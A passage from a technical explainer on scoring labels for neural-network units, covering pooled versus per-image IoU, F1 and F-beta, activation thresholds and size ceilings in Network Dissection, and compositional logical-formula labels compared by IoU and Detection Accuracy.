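With pixel-level labels, a single pair of unit and concept already involves many images, and researchers combine them in two ways. Network Dissection pools the counts over the whole dataset, while per-image averaging computes an IoU for each image and takes the mean. The two are often called micro and macro IoU:

pooled IoU = (sum of intersections) / (sum of unions)

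per-image IoU = mean of (intersection / union)

Suppose a unit covers most of a large dog in one photograph, with an intersection of 900 pixels and a union of 1,000, and entirely misses a 10-pixel dog in another. Pooled IoU is 900/1,010, or 0.89, but the per-image mean is 0.45. Pooling gives each pixel equal weight, so large objects dominate, while averaging gives each image equal weight.

Pang and Zhao (2026), in *From Formulas to Protocols*, measured the effect with 300 computer-generated masks, each marking the region a model should find. They compared two kinds of simulated prediction, a smoothed copy of the mask and a smoothed copy without the smallest pieces. The mean per-image score, excluding empty images, was 0.88 for the full copies and 0.69 for those with pieces missing. Pooled over the dataset, the scores were 0.97 and 0.94, a much smaller difference because the missing pieces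 were so small. The full copies scored higher both ways in this experiment, but Pang and Zhao warn that the order can change.

IoU is undefined when an image lacks the concept and the unit is inactive throughout, because the intersection and union are both zero. A fifth of Pang and Zhao's masks were empty. Scoring those cases as 0 lowered the mean for the full copies to 0.70, and scoring them as 1 raised it to 0.90, with no change in any prediction. The problem would be worse for labelling units, because most images in a broad dataset lack any given concept. Pooling avoids it, because such images add nothing to the total intersection or the total union. That is a good reason to pool when choosing labels, if the researcher accepts that a few large objects may determine the score.

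The conversion between F1 and IoU holds for scores computed from data pooled across all images, but not for averages of per-image scores. A mean IoU of 0.5 could correspond to different mean F1 scores, depending on how much the scores vary between images.

### Swapping the unit and the concept

Precision and recall swap if we treat the concept as the truth and the unit as its detector, instead of the reverse. F1 and IoU stay the same, because their formulas use the two error cells only through their sum, u + c. F1 and IoU figures from papers with opposite conventions therefore need no conversion.

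Because F1 and IoU treat precision and recall symmetrically, they don't show whether a label is too broad or too narrow. A label with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5 is too broad, and one with a recall of 0.5 and a precision of 1 is too narrow, but both have an IoU of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. Christen and colleagues recommend never reporting F1 without precision and recall. In their example, two classifiers are tested on the same 1,000 objects, of which 300 are positive. One has a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.65, the other has a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.93, and both have an F1 of 0.77. Precision and recall also show how to improve a unit's label, by narrowing it if precision is low or broadening it if recall is low.

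### Whether both errors should count equally

The definition of a good label doesn't require the two errors to matter equally. In *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, Powers (2015) notes that the general F-measure allows different weights and that equal weighting is just the common choice. He also makes the stronger claim that the measure is unsuitable for most contexts.

For someone who does want unequal weights, Van Rijsbergen's original measure already has them. F-beta includes a number β that expresses how many times as important recall is as precision:

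F-beta = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

With β = 1 this is F1. It approaches precision as β approaches 0, and recall as β grows without limit. With β = 2, "animal" scores 0.83 for the pet neuron and "dog" scores 0.71, the reverse of their order under F1. With β = 0.5, "dog" scores 0.91 and "animal" scores 0.56. "Pet" scores 1 each time because its precision and recall are both perfect. For any β above zero, only a perfect match can score 1, so the choice of β affects only the order of the imperfect matches.

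The Tversky index, named after the psychologist Amos Tversky, applies weights directly to the two error cells:

Tversky index = b / (b + v·u + w·c)

Here v is the weight of a unit-only input and w is the weight of a concept-only input. Setting both to 1 gives IoU, and setting both to 1/2 gives F1. Setting v = 1 and w = 0 gives recall, and setting v = 0 and w = 1 gives precision. F-beta covers the cases where the weights add up to 1, with v = β²/(1 + β²).

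Separate weights are useful if a researcher trusts one cell less than the other. When annotators have probably overlooked many dogs, some unit-only photographs are correct matches, and a low v reduces the penalty for them. In the dog example, lowering v from 1 to 0.25 while keeping w at 1 raises the score from 0.57 to 0.64. With unequal weights, however, the score no longer treats unit and concept symmetrically, so a paper that uses them has to state its convention. The weights are also hard to justify. Christen and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend equal importance as a conventional standard.

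### Weights that shift with the label

A subtler objection is that F1 does not really weight precision and recall equally. Hand and Christen, in *A note on using the F-measure for evaluating data linkage algorithms*, show that F1 is also a weighted arithmetic mean:

F1 = pR + (1 − p)P, where p = |A| / (|A| + |C|)

They studied programs that decide which records in two databases refer to the same person. The weight p depends on how many matches a program predicts, so using F1 to compare programs holds each one to a different standard. In their view, the importance of recall should depend on the problem and the user, never on the program being evaluated.

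The same happens with labels. For the pet neuron, recall has a weight of 0.75 for the label "cat" and 0.33 for "animal", because "animal" has a much larger concept set. The lower measure always gets the larger weight.

Hand and Christen suggest making every program predict the same number of matches. This is impossible when choosing among concepts for one unit, because the dataset determines how many images show a cat or an animal. It is easy when ranking units by their fit to a single concept, as Fan and colleagues do. If the same fraction of activations counts as active for every unit, all the active sets have the same size and p is constant. But then only the overlap varies, so recall or precision alone would rank the units the same way as F1.

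Christen and colleagues instead offer an arithmetic mean of precision and recall with weights fixed in advance. This would be worse than F1 for choosing labels, because equal weights would again give "any image" a score above 0.5 for every unit that is ever active. F1 avoids this because its weight shifts towards precision as the label gets broader. The objection to this shifting weight is strong if a user can state a constant rate at which precision is worth trading for recall. But people who label units can rarely state one, and they have good reason to reject a label with very low precision or very low recall.

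### The case for IoU as the easier score to interpret

Hand, Christen and Kirielle accept F1's rankings but find its values hard to interpret, because precision and recall each estimate a probability and their harmonic mean does not. They therefore propose converting F1 into F1 / (2 − F1), which they call F* ("F-star"). This equals PR / (P + R − PR), where P is precision and R is recall. They acknowledge that F* is the Jaccard coefficient, which is another name for IoU.

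They argue that F* describes a share of actual cases. In the dog example, 70 photographs remain after excluding those where the unit is inactive and no dog is present. Of these, 40 both show a dog and activate the unit, so F* is 40/70, or 0.57. Someone who doesn't know what a harmonic mean is can understand this and check it by counting.

F1 is easier to interpret than they suggest, because it equals the overlap divided by the average size of the two sets (40/55 in the example). But 55 is the average of 50 and 60, not the size of any group of photographs, so F1 can't be read as a share of cases.

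They also describe a different conversion, F / (2(1 − F)), which gives the number of correct matches per error. For the dog unit this is 40/30, or 1.33. It is just as easy to explain, but it has no upper limit, so they prefer F*.

The choice between F1 and IoU does not affect which label scores highest. It matters when a researcher has to decide whether that label is good enough to believe, or has to explain the score to someone else. For both purposes, IoU is the better number to report, alongside precision and recall.

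## The activation threshold and the limit it sets on the score

The threshold that turns a unit's activations into an active set affects which label wins and how high it can score. The usual rule is top-α thresholding. The researcher picks a fraction α and finds the threshold T for which

P(a > T) = α

where a is the unit's activation on an input drawn at random. In Network Dissection, α is 0.005. A fixed activation value would be a poor substitute, because units differ in scale and the same value might admit half of one unit's activations and none of another's. Top-α thresholding gives every unit the same firing rate, which is the fraction of inputs on which it counts as active.

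The choice of α can determine a unit's label. Suppose a unit responds most strongly to spaniels, then to other dogs, then to other mammals, and least to everything else. Of 1,000 photographs, 20 show spaniels, 80 show other dogs and 100 show other mammals.

| α | Active set | IoU with "spaniel" | IoU with "dog" | IoU with "mammal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 20 spaniels | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.10 | 100 dogs | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 |
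| 0.20 | 200 mammals | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The unit is the same at all three thresholds, but a different label gets a perfect score at each. Each label is correct, but only for the activations above its own threshold.

### How Network Dissection gets from masks to a score

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method that the longer paper by Zhou and colleagues extends. The method computes each unit's threshold once, over every position in the unit's activation maps for the whole Broden dataset.

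Broden's labels are masks that mark the pixels where a concept is present. Masks for objects, parts and materials follow their outlines, while scene and texture labels cover the whole image. A program gave every pixel one of eleven colour names. A pixel can belong to several masks, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts towards "cat", "leg" and "black".

Bau and colleagues enlarge the unit's coarse map by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps between positions with weighted averages of their neighbours, and then apply the threshold. Because they chose the threshold using the coarse map, the share of active pixels in the enlarged map is approximately, not exactly, 0.5%.

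A coarse map can also lower the score. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) used a similar procedure and found that the last convolutional layer of GoogLeNet outlined concepts less well than that of VGG, another image classifier. They attribute this to GoogLeNet's lower resolution, 7 × 7 positions compared with VGG's 14 × 14. An earlier GoogLeNet layer with 14 × 14 positions did better than VGG's last one. Differences in IoU between networks can therefore come partly from map size.

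The score also depends on which images are included. Bau and colleagues compute the IoU for "dog" over all images with object labels, whether or not they contain a dog, whereas Fong and Vedaldi use only the images that contain the concept.

The two rules can give very different scores. Suppose the photographs of dogs contain 100,000 dog pixels, and a unit is active on 50,000 of them and on 10,000 other pixels in the same photographs. Over these photographs alone, IoU is 50,000/110,000, or 0.45. If the unit is also active on 200,000 pixels in photographs without dogs, IoU over all the photographs is 50,000/310,000, or 0.16. The narrower rule suits Fong and Vedaldi's question of how well a unit outlines a concept known to be present, but it is a poor rule for labelling a unit because it ignores the unit's activity in photographs without the concept.

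### The size ceiling

Two sets of very different sizes cannot have a high IoU. Their intersection is at most as large as the smaller set, and their union is at least as large as the larger one, so

IoU ≤ min(|A|, |C|) / max(|A|, |C|)

IoU reaches this limit when the smaller set lies entirely inside the larger one. The corresponding limit for F1 is 2·min(|A|, |C|) / (|A| + |C|).

Top-α thresholding fixes the size of A in advance, so the maximum IoU depends only on how many pixels the concept covers. With α = 0.005, A covers 0.5% of the pixels. If the concept covers a fraction c of the same pixels, the IoU can be at most 0.005/c when c is above 0.005, and at most c/0.005 when c is below it. So a concept that covers more than 12.5% or less than 0.02% of the pixels cannot reach the cut-off of 0.04, even if one set contains the other.

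| Share of pixels with the concept | Highest IoU at α = 0.005 | Highest IoU at α = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 0.5% | 1 | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 9.1% | 0.055 | 0.44 |
| 25% | 0.02 | 0.16 |

The limit can be severe for colours. Every pixel in Broden has exactly one of eleven colour names, so the average colour covers 1/11 of the pixels, or 9.1%. For a colour of that size, the highest possible IoU is 0.055, just above the cut-off, and a unit passes only if at least about 74% of its active pixels have that colour. If a colour covers more than an eighth of all pixels, no unit can count as a detector for it, even if all of the unit's active pixels have that colour.

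For the other categories, the choice of images shifts these limits. Bau and colleagues set the threshold on all of Broden but compute IoU on only part of it, where a unit may be active on more or less than 0.5% of the pixels. If the unit is active on a share s of those pixels, the concept has to cover between 0.04s and 25s of them for the IoU to reach 0.04.

The limits of 12.5% and 0.02% apply directly to colours, because all images have colour labels, but the ceiling for textures varies from unit to unit. Broden has 47 textures with an average of 140 images each, so at most about 6,600 of its more than 60,000 images have texture labels. If the images are of equal size, a unit active only on texture images could be active on nearly 5% of their pixels, and the ceiling would then exclude hardly any textures. A unit active on only 0.05% of those pixels could not match a texture that covers more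 than 1.25% of them, and the average texture covers about 2%.

### When IoU behaves like precision or recall

If the active set is much smaller than the concept set, the union is barely larger than C. IoU is then almost |A∩C|/|C|, which is precision. More exactly,

precision / (1 + |A|/|C|) ≤ IoU ≤ precision

For example, if A has 500 pixels, C has 20,000 and they share 400, then recall is 400/500 = 0.8, precision is 400/20,000 = 0.02, and IoU also rounds to 0.02. The high recall makes almost no difference to the score. If the concept set is much smaller than the active set, IoU approaches recall, by the same argument with A and C exchanged. F1 approaches twice precision when the active set is much smaller, and twice recall when the concept set is much smaller.

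With a very tight threshold, IoU therefore accepts labels that are too narrow, as precision does, and with a very loose one it accepts labels that are too broad, as recall does. It guards against both errors only when the active set and the plausible concepts are roughly similar in size.

Zhou and colleagues found a pattern of this kind when they varied α from 0.0025 to 0.04 for the deepest convolutional layer of AlexNet. With α below 0.005, the method identified fewer objects. At looser thresholds, it gave more units general labels such as colours and textures. One unit responded selectively to paintings and another to horses, but "brown" had the highest IoU for both at loose thresholds.

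They conclude that both units are also generally sensitive to brown, and that a tight threshold better reveals what distinguishes them. The ceiling on IoU may also help explain the change, since an average colour can reach at most 0.028 at α = 0.0025 but 0.44 at α = 0.04. Some units would therefore probably switch to colour labels even if their weaker activations had no special connection with colour.

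### Counting detectors and rotating the layer

Bau and colleagues compare networks by the number of unique detectors in a layer, which is the number of distinct concepts among its detectors' labels. In the last convolutional layer, ResNet had the most, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues later placed DenseNet between ResNet and VGG. Networks trained to classify scenes had more unique detectors than those trained to classify objects, perhaps because recognising a scene depends on recognising several objects in it.

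The number of unique detectors also rose when Bau and colleagues widened the last convolutional layer of a modified AlexNet from 256 units to 768. Widening it further, to 1,024 and 2,048 units, added few new concepts.

Network Dissection's labels agreed best with human judgement in deep layers. Among the units that raters considered interpretable, they approved 71% of the labels in AlexNet's deepest convolutional layer and 37% in its first. Bau and colleagues attribute the low figure to the limited range of colours and textures in Broden. The size ceiling may also contribute, because a threshold of 0.5% makes it hard for any common colour to score highest. For the first layer's colour units, raters approved 92% of the human-written phrases but only 44% of Network Dissection's labels.

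Bau and colleagues also counted unique detectors in their rotation experiment, which replaced a layer's units with random mixtures of them. Rotating the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene-trained AlexNet reduced the count by 80%, and larger partial rotations reduced it more than smaller ones. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the count fell in both.

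Zhou and colleagues retrained the later layers on the original and the rotated activations to check that the rotated layer was still as useful. Classification accuracy was 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with the rotated ones. The fixed α makes the comparison fairer, because every mixture fires as often as the units it replaces and cannot score badly just by firing more or less often. Measuring IoU over the whole dataset also mattered, because the image patches that most activated one mixture for the concept "head" looked highly consistent, but its IoU was lower than that of the best single unit.

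The finding does not hold for every network. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) rotated layers with and without ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative activations with zero. In a ResNet-50 and a ConvNeXt with no ReLU at the rotated output, the share of interpretable units did not fall. ReLU acts on each unit separately, so it treats individual units differently from mixtures of them. Godfrey and colleagues suggest that this may justify studying single units, but only in layers with certain activation functions.

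### The dispute over the 0.04 cut-off

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, calls the cut-off of 0.04 surprisingly low and complains that Bau and colleagues do not explain it. He notes that even the best examples they show have an IoU of at most 0.3. In ResNet, only a small fraction of units pass the cut-off. Only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit, but as many as 37 units match "airplane".

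Bau and colleagues partly anticipated the objection by noting that the ranking of the networks is stable at other cut-offs. This supports comparisons between networks, but it does not show that a unit with an IoU of 0.05 detects anything in the ordinary sense.

This limit weakens the criticism somewhat, because an IoU should be judged against the highest value that the threshold allows. Freiesleben reads an IoU of 0.3 as a match of only 30%. But if a unit is active on 0.5% of the pixels and a concept covers 1.7% of them, the highest possible IoU is about 0.3, and the unit reaches it only if the concept covers every active pixel.

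It also helps to know what chance alone would produce. If a unit's activity has no connection with a concept that covers a fraction c of the pixels, the expected overlap is αc, which gives an IoU of about

αc / (α + c − αc)

When α and c are both 0.005, the IoU expected by chance is 0.0025. The cut-off is 16 times as high, so a unit that passes it is probably associated with the concept. Yet more than nine in ten active pixels of a unit exactly at the cut-off would lack the concept, so the label would describe the unit very poorly.

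Recall can show whether low scores come from the ceiling or from bad labels. If the ceiling were the main problem for large concepts, recall would be high and only precision would be low. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) reports both measures under other names. For the last layer of a ResNet18, the labels chosen by Network Dissection had a mean IoU of 0.05, a mean precision of 0.15 and a mean recall of 0.14, which means that on average only about one active pixel in seven had the concept in the label. This supports Freiesleben's doubts, since a size limit cannot account for such low recall together with such low precision.

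It is better to report IoU unchanged, along with |A| and |C|, than to divide it by its ceiling. Dividing would let every concept reach 1, but it would also give a score of exactly 1 to every concept that contains the active set or lies inside it, as the overlap coefficient does.

### Other ways to set the threshold

Instead of adopting a conventional value of α, a researcher can tune it on validation units whose correct labels are known, such as the output units of an image classifier. They try several values, keep the one at which IoU most often picks the right class, and apply it to the units without known labels. How well this value works depends on how similar the two groups of units are. If each class makes up one photograph in a thousand, tuning on the output units will give an α near 0.001, which would be far too low for a hidden unit that responds to grass in a fifth of the photographs.

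Tuning a separate threshold for each pair of unit and concept, as Gale and colleagues did for the Monarch butterfly unit, avoids this mismatch. But each candidate label then has its own active set, so the highest-scoring label may describe a different range of activations from the other labels.

Another option is to count any activation above zero, as Huang and colleagues did when they measured recall for neurons in GPT-2 XL. Each unit then keeps its own firing rate, and the method suits sparse-autoencoder features, which are zero on most inputs. Top-α thresholding can fail for these features. If a feature is above zero on only 0.1% of tokens, no threshold leaves exactly 0.5% above it, so the researcher has to accept a smaller active set or count some zeros as active. For ordinary neurons, however, a zero threshold counts the weakest response the same as the strongest. It is also arbitrary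 in layers without ReLU, where zero is a value in the middle of the range.

La Rosa and colleagues divide each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges instead of using a single threshold. They find the ranges with K-means, an algorithm that groups similar values, and treat each range as a separate active set. For each range, they search for the label with the highest IoU. A label can combine up to three concepts with "or", "and" and "and not". The table below shows the results for ResNet18, which uses ReLU. The last column gives the share of ranges with what they call unspecialised labels, such as "black or blue or grey".

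| Activation range | Mean IoU | Mean recall | Mean precision | Unspecialised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0% |

The lowest range has the highest IoU, but its labels are the least informative about the unit. The same few labels recur across many units. When La Rosa and colleagues ran the method on untrained networks, they got labels of this kind for every range, so they regard these labels as defaults that the search returns when activations are random.

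The formula for chance overlap explains why. For a given active set, the expected IoU of an unrelated concept rises with the concept's size, so the search tends to settle on large unions of colours. The expected IoU also rises with the size of the active set. If a unit is active on a random third of the pixels and the label covers half of all pixels, the IoU is 0.25 by chance. Scores from ranges of different sizes are therefore not comparable, and the fall from 0.27 to 0.09 does not mean that higher activations match concepts less well.

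Activations near zero seem to be uninformative, rather than low activations in general. La Rosa and colleagues also tested a layer of DenseNet161 without ReLU, where activations can be negative and the middle range contains those closest to zero. In that layer, 95% of the middle ranges had unspecialised labels, compared with 5% of the lowest ranges and 5% of the highest. A top-0.5% threshold would miss whatever concepts the strongly negative activations encode.

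In ReLU layers, La Rosa and colleagues describe a progression between the near-zero and the highest activations, from general concepts such as buildings and sky to more specific objects. Weaker activations often fall on the area around the object that produces the strongest ones. One unit responded to streets in every activation range, in increasingly specific settings. Another was labelled "windmill", "closet" and "amusement park" in different ranges. They inspected 128 units by hand and judged that about 15% had related labels in all ranges, although they warn that this is subjective.

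The shift towards colours at looser thresholds that Zhou and colleagues saw also appeared in this study. La Rosa and colleagues argue that concept size cannot explain it, because colours and objects have similar average areas but respond to the threshold in opposite ways. This argument is weak if the areas are averages per image, since the ceiling depends on total area and a colour appears in far more images than an object does. Their other argument is stronger. They divided the activations into ranges that contained equal shares of the total, and the mix of label types still differed between the highest and lowest ranges. The active sets were the same size and therefore had the same ceiling, so the difference must come from what the unit responds to at each level.

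They also tested whether the lower ranges affect the model's predictions. Masking the top 0.5% of activations changed 12.9% of ResNet18's predictions. Masking the lowest of the five ranges changed 9.7%, and masking any one of the other four changed between 11.6% and 13.8%. These figures show that the model uses many activations that a top-0.5% threshold discards. They do not show which individual activations matter most, because the ranges contain different numbers of activations.

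## Choosing a label when no single concept fits

F1 and IoU can identify the right concept only if it is among the candidates. Without "pet" on the list, the concept with the highest IoU for the hypothetical pet neuron is "dog", at 0.67. Precision is 1 and recall is 0.67, so a researcher can see that a third of the active images show something other than a dog, but not what it is. If the cat image showed a teapot instead, the label and the scores would be the same. A researcher therefore can't tell from them whether the neuron has one meaning that isn't on the list, two unrelated meanings, or one meaning and an occasional error.

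### Units with several meanings and units that need a context

Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. Any single label for such a unit gets a low score, even if the unit responds perfectly to each of them. Take a unit that is active on exactly the inputs that show one of k concepts, where the concepts are equally common and never occur together. Each concept alone has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/k, so

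IoU = 1/k

F1 = 2/(k + 1)

If a unit has two meanings, their labels tie at an IoU of 0.5. If it has 25, each label has an IoU of 0.04, so none exceeds Network Dissection's cut-off, even though the unit's activations are never wrong.

Other units respond to a concept only in some contexts, which lowers the label's precision rather than its recall. If 100 photographs show birds and a unit is active on only the 30 where the bird is flying, the label "bird" has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.3 and an IoU of 0.3. A list of single-word labels may include "bird" and "sky" but have no label for a bird in the sky.

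### Joining concepts with AND, OR and NOT

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) proposes labels that combine concepts into logical formulas. "Dog OR cat" covers inputs that show either animal, "bird AND sky" covers inputs that show both, and "water AND NOT blue" covers water of any other colour. Each formula defines a new concept set, and its IoU with the active set is calculated as it would be for a single concept.

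For the pet neuron, "dog OR cat" covers the same images as the missing concept "pet" and has an IoU of 1. If 35 of the 100 bird photographs show the sky, including the 30 that activate the bird unit, "bird AND sky" has an IoU of 30/35, or 0.86.

An OR can also help when the match is imperfect. In the example with 1,000 photographs, the unit was active on 40 dog photographs and 10 others. Suppose 8 of those 10 show cats, the dataset has 12 cat photographs in all, and no photograph shows both animals.

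| Label | Both | Unit only | Concept only | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 40 | 10 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Cat | 8 | 42 | 4 | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Dog OR cat | 48 | 2 | 24 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

Adding "cat" raises recall and leaves precision where it was, so IoU goes up.

With about 1,100 concepts and three ways of joining them, there are roughly 12 billion formulas that chain three concepts, too many to score one by one. Mu and Andreas therefore use beam search, which keeps only a few candidates at each step. They score each concept on its own, keep the ten with the highest IoU, extend each of these with every concept on the list, and again keep the best ten. They repeat this until the formulas reach a maximum number of concepts.

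They tested this on the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet18 trained to classify scenes, counting each unit's top 0.5% of activations as active. The mean IoU rose 68%, from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten. Longer formulas added little. One unit labelled "bullring" had an IoU of 0.05. Its best three-concept formula scored 0.12, and its best ten-concept formula scored 0.17. The ten-concept formula listed pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and other sports grounds, and excluded football fields.

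Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 units by hand. They judged that 31% were polysemantic and that the other 88 units had learned a meaningful combination of concepts. For 50 of these, the words in the formula were clearly related, such as kinds of tower. Another 10 responded to a concept with an exception, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The remaining 28 had formulas that listed seemingly unrelated things with a shared visual pattern. For example, "cradle OR bus OR fire escape" described a unit that responds to vertical rails, for which Broden has no label.

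A formula with many ORs may therefore describe a unit with several meanings, or it may be a roundabout way of naming one concept that the list lacks. IoU is the same in both cases, so Mu and Andreas had to look at the images to tell them apart.

Mu and Andreas also used the formulas to predict how the model would behave. The unit for water that isn't blue contributed to the answer "swimming hole". When they made the water in a photograph blue, the prediction changed to "grotto", both in the network they had studied and in several others. This is better evidence for the "not blue" part of the formula than a rise in IoU could be. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) criticises Mu and Andreas for not validating "groundedness", which means testing separately whether an explanation is true to the model or useful to people. The edited photographs partly address this criticism,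 but they cover only a few chosen units.

### Why longer formulas score higher

Raising the maximum formula length can never lower the highest available IoU, because the shorter formulas remain available. Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021) object in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* that comparing explanations by IoU therefore favours longer formulas by design, whether or not they are better explanations.

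Some algebra shows how little an extra concept has to contribute. Suppose an OR adds g inputs on which the unit is active and e on which it is inactive. The g inputs were already in the union because the unit was active on them, so only the e inputs enlarge it:

new IoU = (|A∩C| + g) / (|A∪C| + e)

The new IoU is higher than the old one whenever g/e is greater than the old IoU. In the example, "cat" adds 8 active photographs and 4 inactive ones, a ratio of 2, which is well above 0.57. But when the old IoU is 0.059, the mean for single concepts in ResNet18, an extra concept raises the score if it adds at least one active pixel for every 16 inactive ones. The score can therefore rise even when the unit is inactive on about 94% of the added pixels.

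Such a concept does have some relation to the unit. If a unit is active on 0.5% of pixels, an unrelated concept would add one active pixel for every 199 inactive ones, so for an addition to help, the unit must be active on the added pixels at about 11 times the chance rate. But a reader who sees the concept in a formula will probably assume a much closer connection.

Similarly, an AND NOT raises IoU if the ratio of active to inactive inputs it removes from the concept set is less than the old IoU. When the old IoU is low, an AND NOT therefore helps only if it removes far fewer active inputs than inactive ones.

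Testing the formula on new images would show whether it had fitted chance features of the first set. It would not filter out a weak but real association, which would appear in the new images too.

### Detection Accuracy as a check on length

Makinwa and colleagues propose a different measure for comparing formulas of different lengths:

Detection Accuracy = (images where the unit is active on the labelled region) / (images that contain the labelled region)

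This is precision at the level of whole images, except that at least one active pixel has to fall on the right part of the image. The table shows the share of units in four networks for which a formula of three concepts scored higher than a single concept.

| Network | Formula higher on IoU | Formula higher on Detection Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 99.8% | 43% |
| AlexNet | 100% | 61% |
| ResNet50 | 99.95% | 45% |
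| DenseNet161 | 99.95% | 43% |

So Detection Accuracy doesn't automatically reward longer labels, but it can favor labels that are too narrow, which is the weakness of precision. When two concepts never appear in the same image, the score for joining them with OR lies between their separate scores, so it can never exceed the higher one. Suppose the pet neuron is active on the cat and only one of the two dogs. Detection Accuracy is 1 for "cat" and 0.67 for "dog OR cat", even though the longer label describes the neuron better.

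Makinwa and colleagues support their measure, Detection Accuracy, by comparing it with how well the model classifies images. For ResNet18's three-concept formulas, they took the images that contained the label and activated the unit. The model's accuracy on these images had a correlation of 0.49 with Detection Accuracy and 0.12 with IoU. But it isn't clear that a good label should go with an accurate model. Mu and Andreas also studied a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, and found that units with higher IoU tended to be active when the model was less accurate, with a correlation of −0.60. The formulas had identified crude shortcuts, such as treating the word "nobody" as a sign of contradiction, and a label can describe a shortcut well even if the shortcut leads to wrong answers.

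Detection Accuracy also did badly when Makinwa and colleagues used it to choose the label from the ten candidates in the beam. It gave 438 of the 512 units in ResNet18 a single concept, and its correlation with model accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.36. It worked better to choose each formula by IoU and stop adding concepts once Detection Accuracy no longer improved. About half the units, 245, then kept a single concept, and the correlation rose to 0.53. Makinwa and colleagues judged that for 179 of those 245, the single concept summed up what the longer formula had listed. Combining the measures this way is sensible because choosing by IoU prevents a label that is too narrow at the start, and stopping by Detection Accuracy keeps weak additions out of the formula.

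### Higher IoU with hardly any more recall

La Rosa and colleagues measured recall and precision by pixel. They call recall "activation coverage" and pixel-level precision "Detection Accuracy", so their Detection Accuracy figures are not comparable with those of Makinwa and colleagues. These are La Rosa and colleagues' averages for single concepts and for formulas of up to three concepts.

| Network and label | IoU | Recall | Precision |
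|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, single concept | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| ResNet18, up to three concepts | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| AlexNet, single concept | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| AlexNet, up to three concepts | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

In the AlexNet result, average IoU rises while average recall and precision both fall. This can't happen for a single unit, but it can happen for averages over many units. Single concepts often have high recall and low precision, or the reverse, and the lower value limits IoU. A label with a recall of 0.28 and a precision of 0.02 has an IoU of about 0.02, whereas one with 0.12 on both has an IoU of 0.06. The spread of recall and precision across units also shrank when La Rosa and colleagues allowed formulas, which fits this explanation.

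Much of the gain in IoU therefore seems to come from better balance. OR and AND let the search bring the concept set closer in size to the active set, which also raises the ceiling on IoU. This is a real improvement on a measure that reflects both precision and recall, but the formulas still cover only about one active pixel in seven, so most of what activates these units remains unexplained.

La Rosa and colleagues also hid everything in each image except the labelled region and measured how similar the unit's activations remained. The average similarity for ResNet18 was 0.62 for single concepts and 0.57 for formulas, where 1 means an identical pattern. This comparison favours single concepts, because most of their labels were scenes, such as "bathroom", which cover the whole image, so nothing was hidden.

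Scene labels are the target of a modified IoU that Harth introduced in 2022 and that La Rosa and colleagues describe. For an image with n pixels, it subtracts a share of the overlap expected by chance before dividing by the union:

modified IoU = (|A∩C| − r·|A||C|/n) / |A∪C|

The number r sets how heavily chance overlap counts. A scene covers all n pixels of its image, so its overlap and chance overlap both equal |A|. With r = 1, every scene label therefore scores 0, while an object that covers a fifth of the image and contains four-fifths of the active pixels keeps three-quarters of its IoU.

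This penalty is useful if a researcher wants to know which part of an image activates a unit. It is a poor choice for a unit that responds to whole scenes, because it rules out the correct label. Longer formulas also keep their advantage under the penalty, since allowing more formulas still cannot lower the best modified score.

### Formulas that beam search misses

Beam search can miss the best formula even if IoU is the right measure to maximise. It never returns to a formula it has dropped, so it cannot find a good combination whose early versions all scored badly. For one unit, it chose "(table OR sink) AND white", with an IoU of 0.036, although "(white AND table) OR sink" uses the same concepts and scores 0.040.

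La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, describe a search that always finds the highest IoU among formulas of up to three concepts, provided the concepts are distinct and added one at a time. The method separates pixels that have only one label from pixels that have several. For pixels with one label, each operator's effect is simple to calculate: OR adds the new concept's pixels to the formula's, AND removes all the formula's pixels, and AND NOT leaves the formula's pixels unchanged. For pixels with several labels, the method calculates the highest and lowest overlap a combination could have.

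These limits give every unfinished formula a best and a worst possible IoU. The search extends the most promising formula first and discards any formula whose best possible IoU is below another's worst. La Rosa and Gilpin estimate that checking every formula for one unit would take about 400 million hours on a dataset like Broden. Their search took about 96 minutes per unit, roughly as long as ordinary beam search, although faster versions of beam search took about two minutes.

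The table compares the two searches on Broden, where labels often overlap. The IoU columns cover only the units for which the searches returned different formulas.

| Network | Units with a different formula | Share of these with the same IoU | Mean IoU, beam search | Mean IoU, guaranteed search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 9% | 17% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 2% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
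| DenseNet161 | 39% | 27% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

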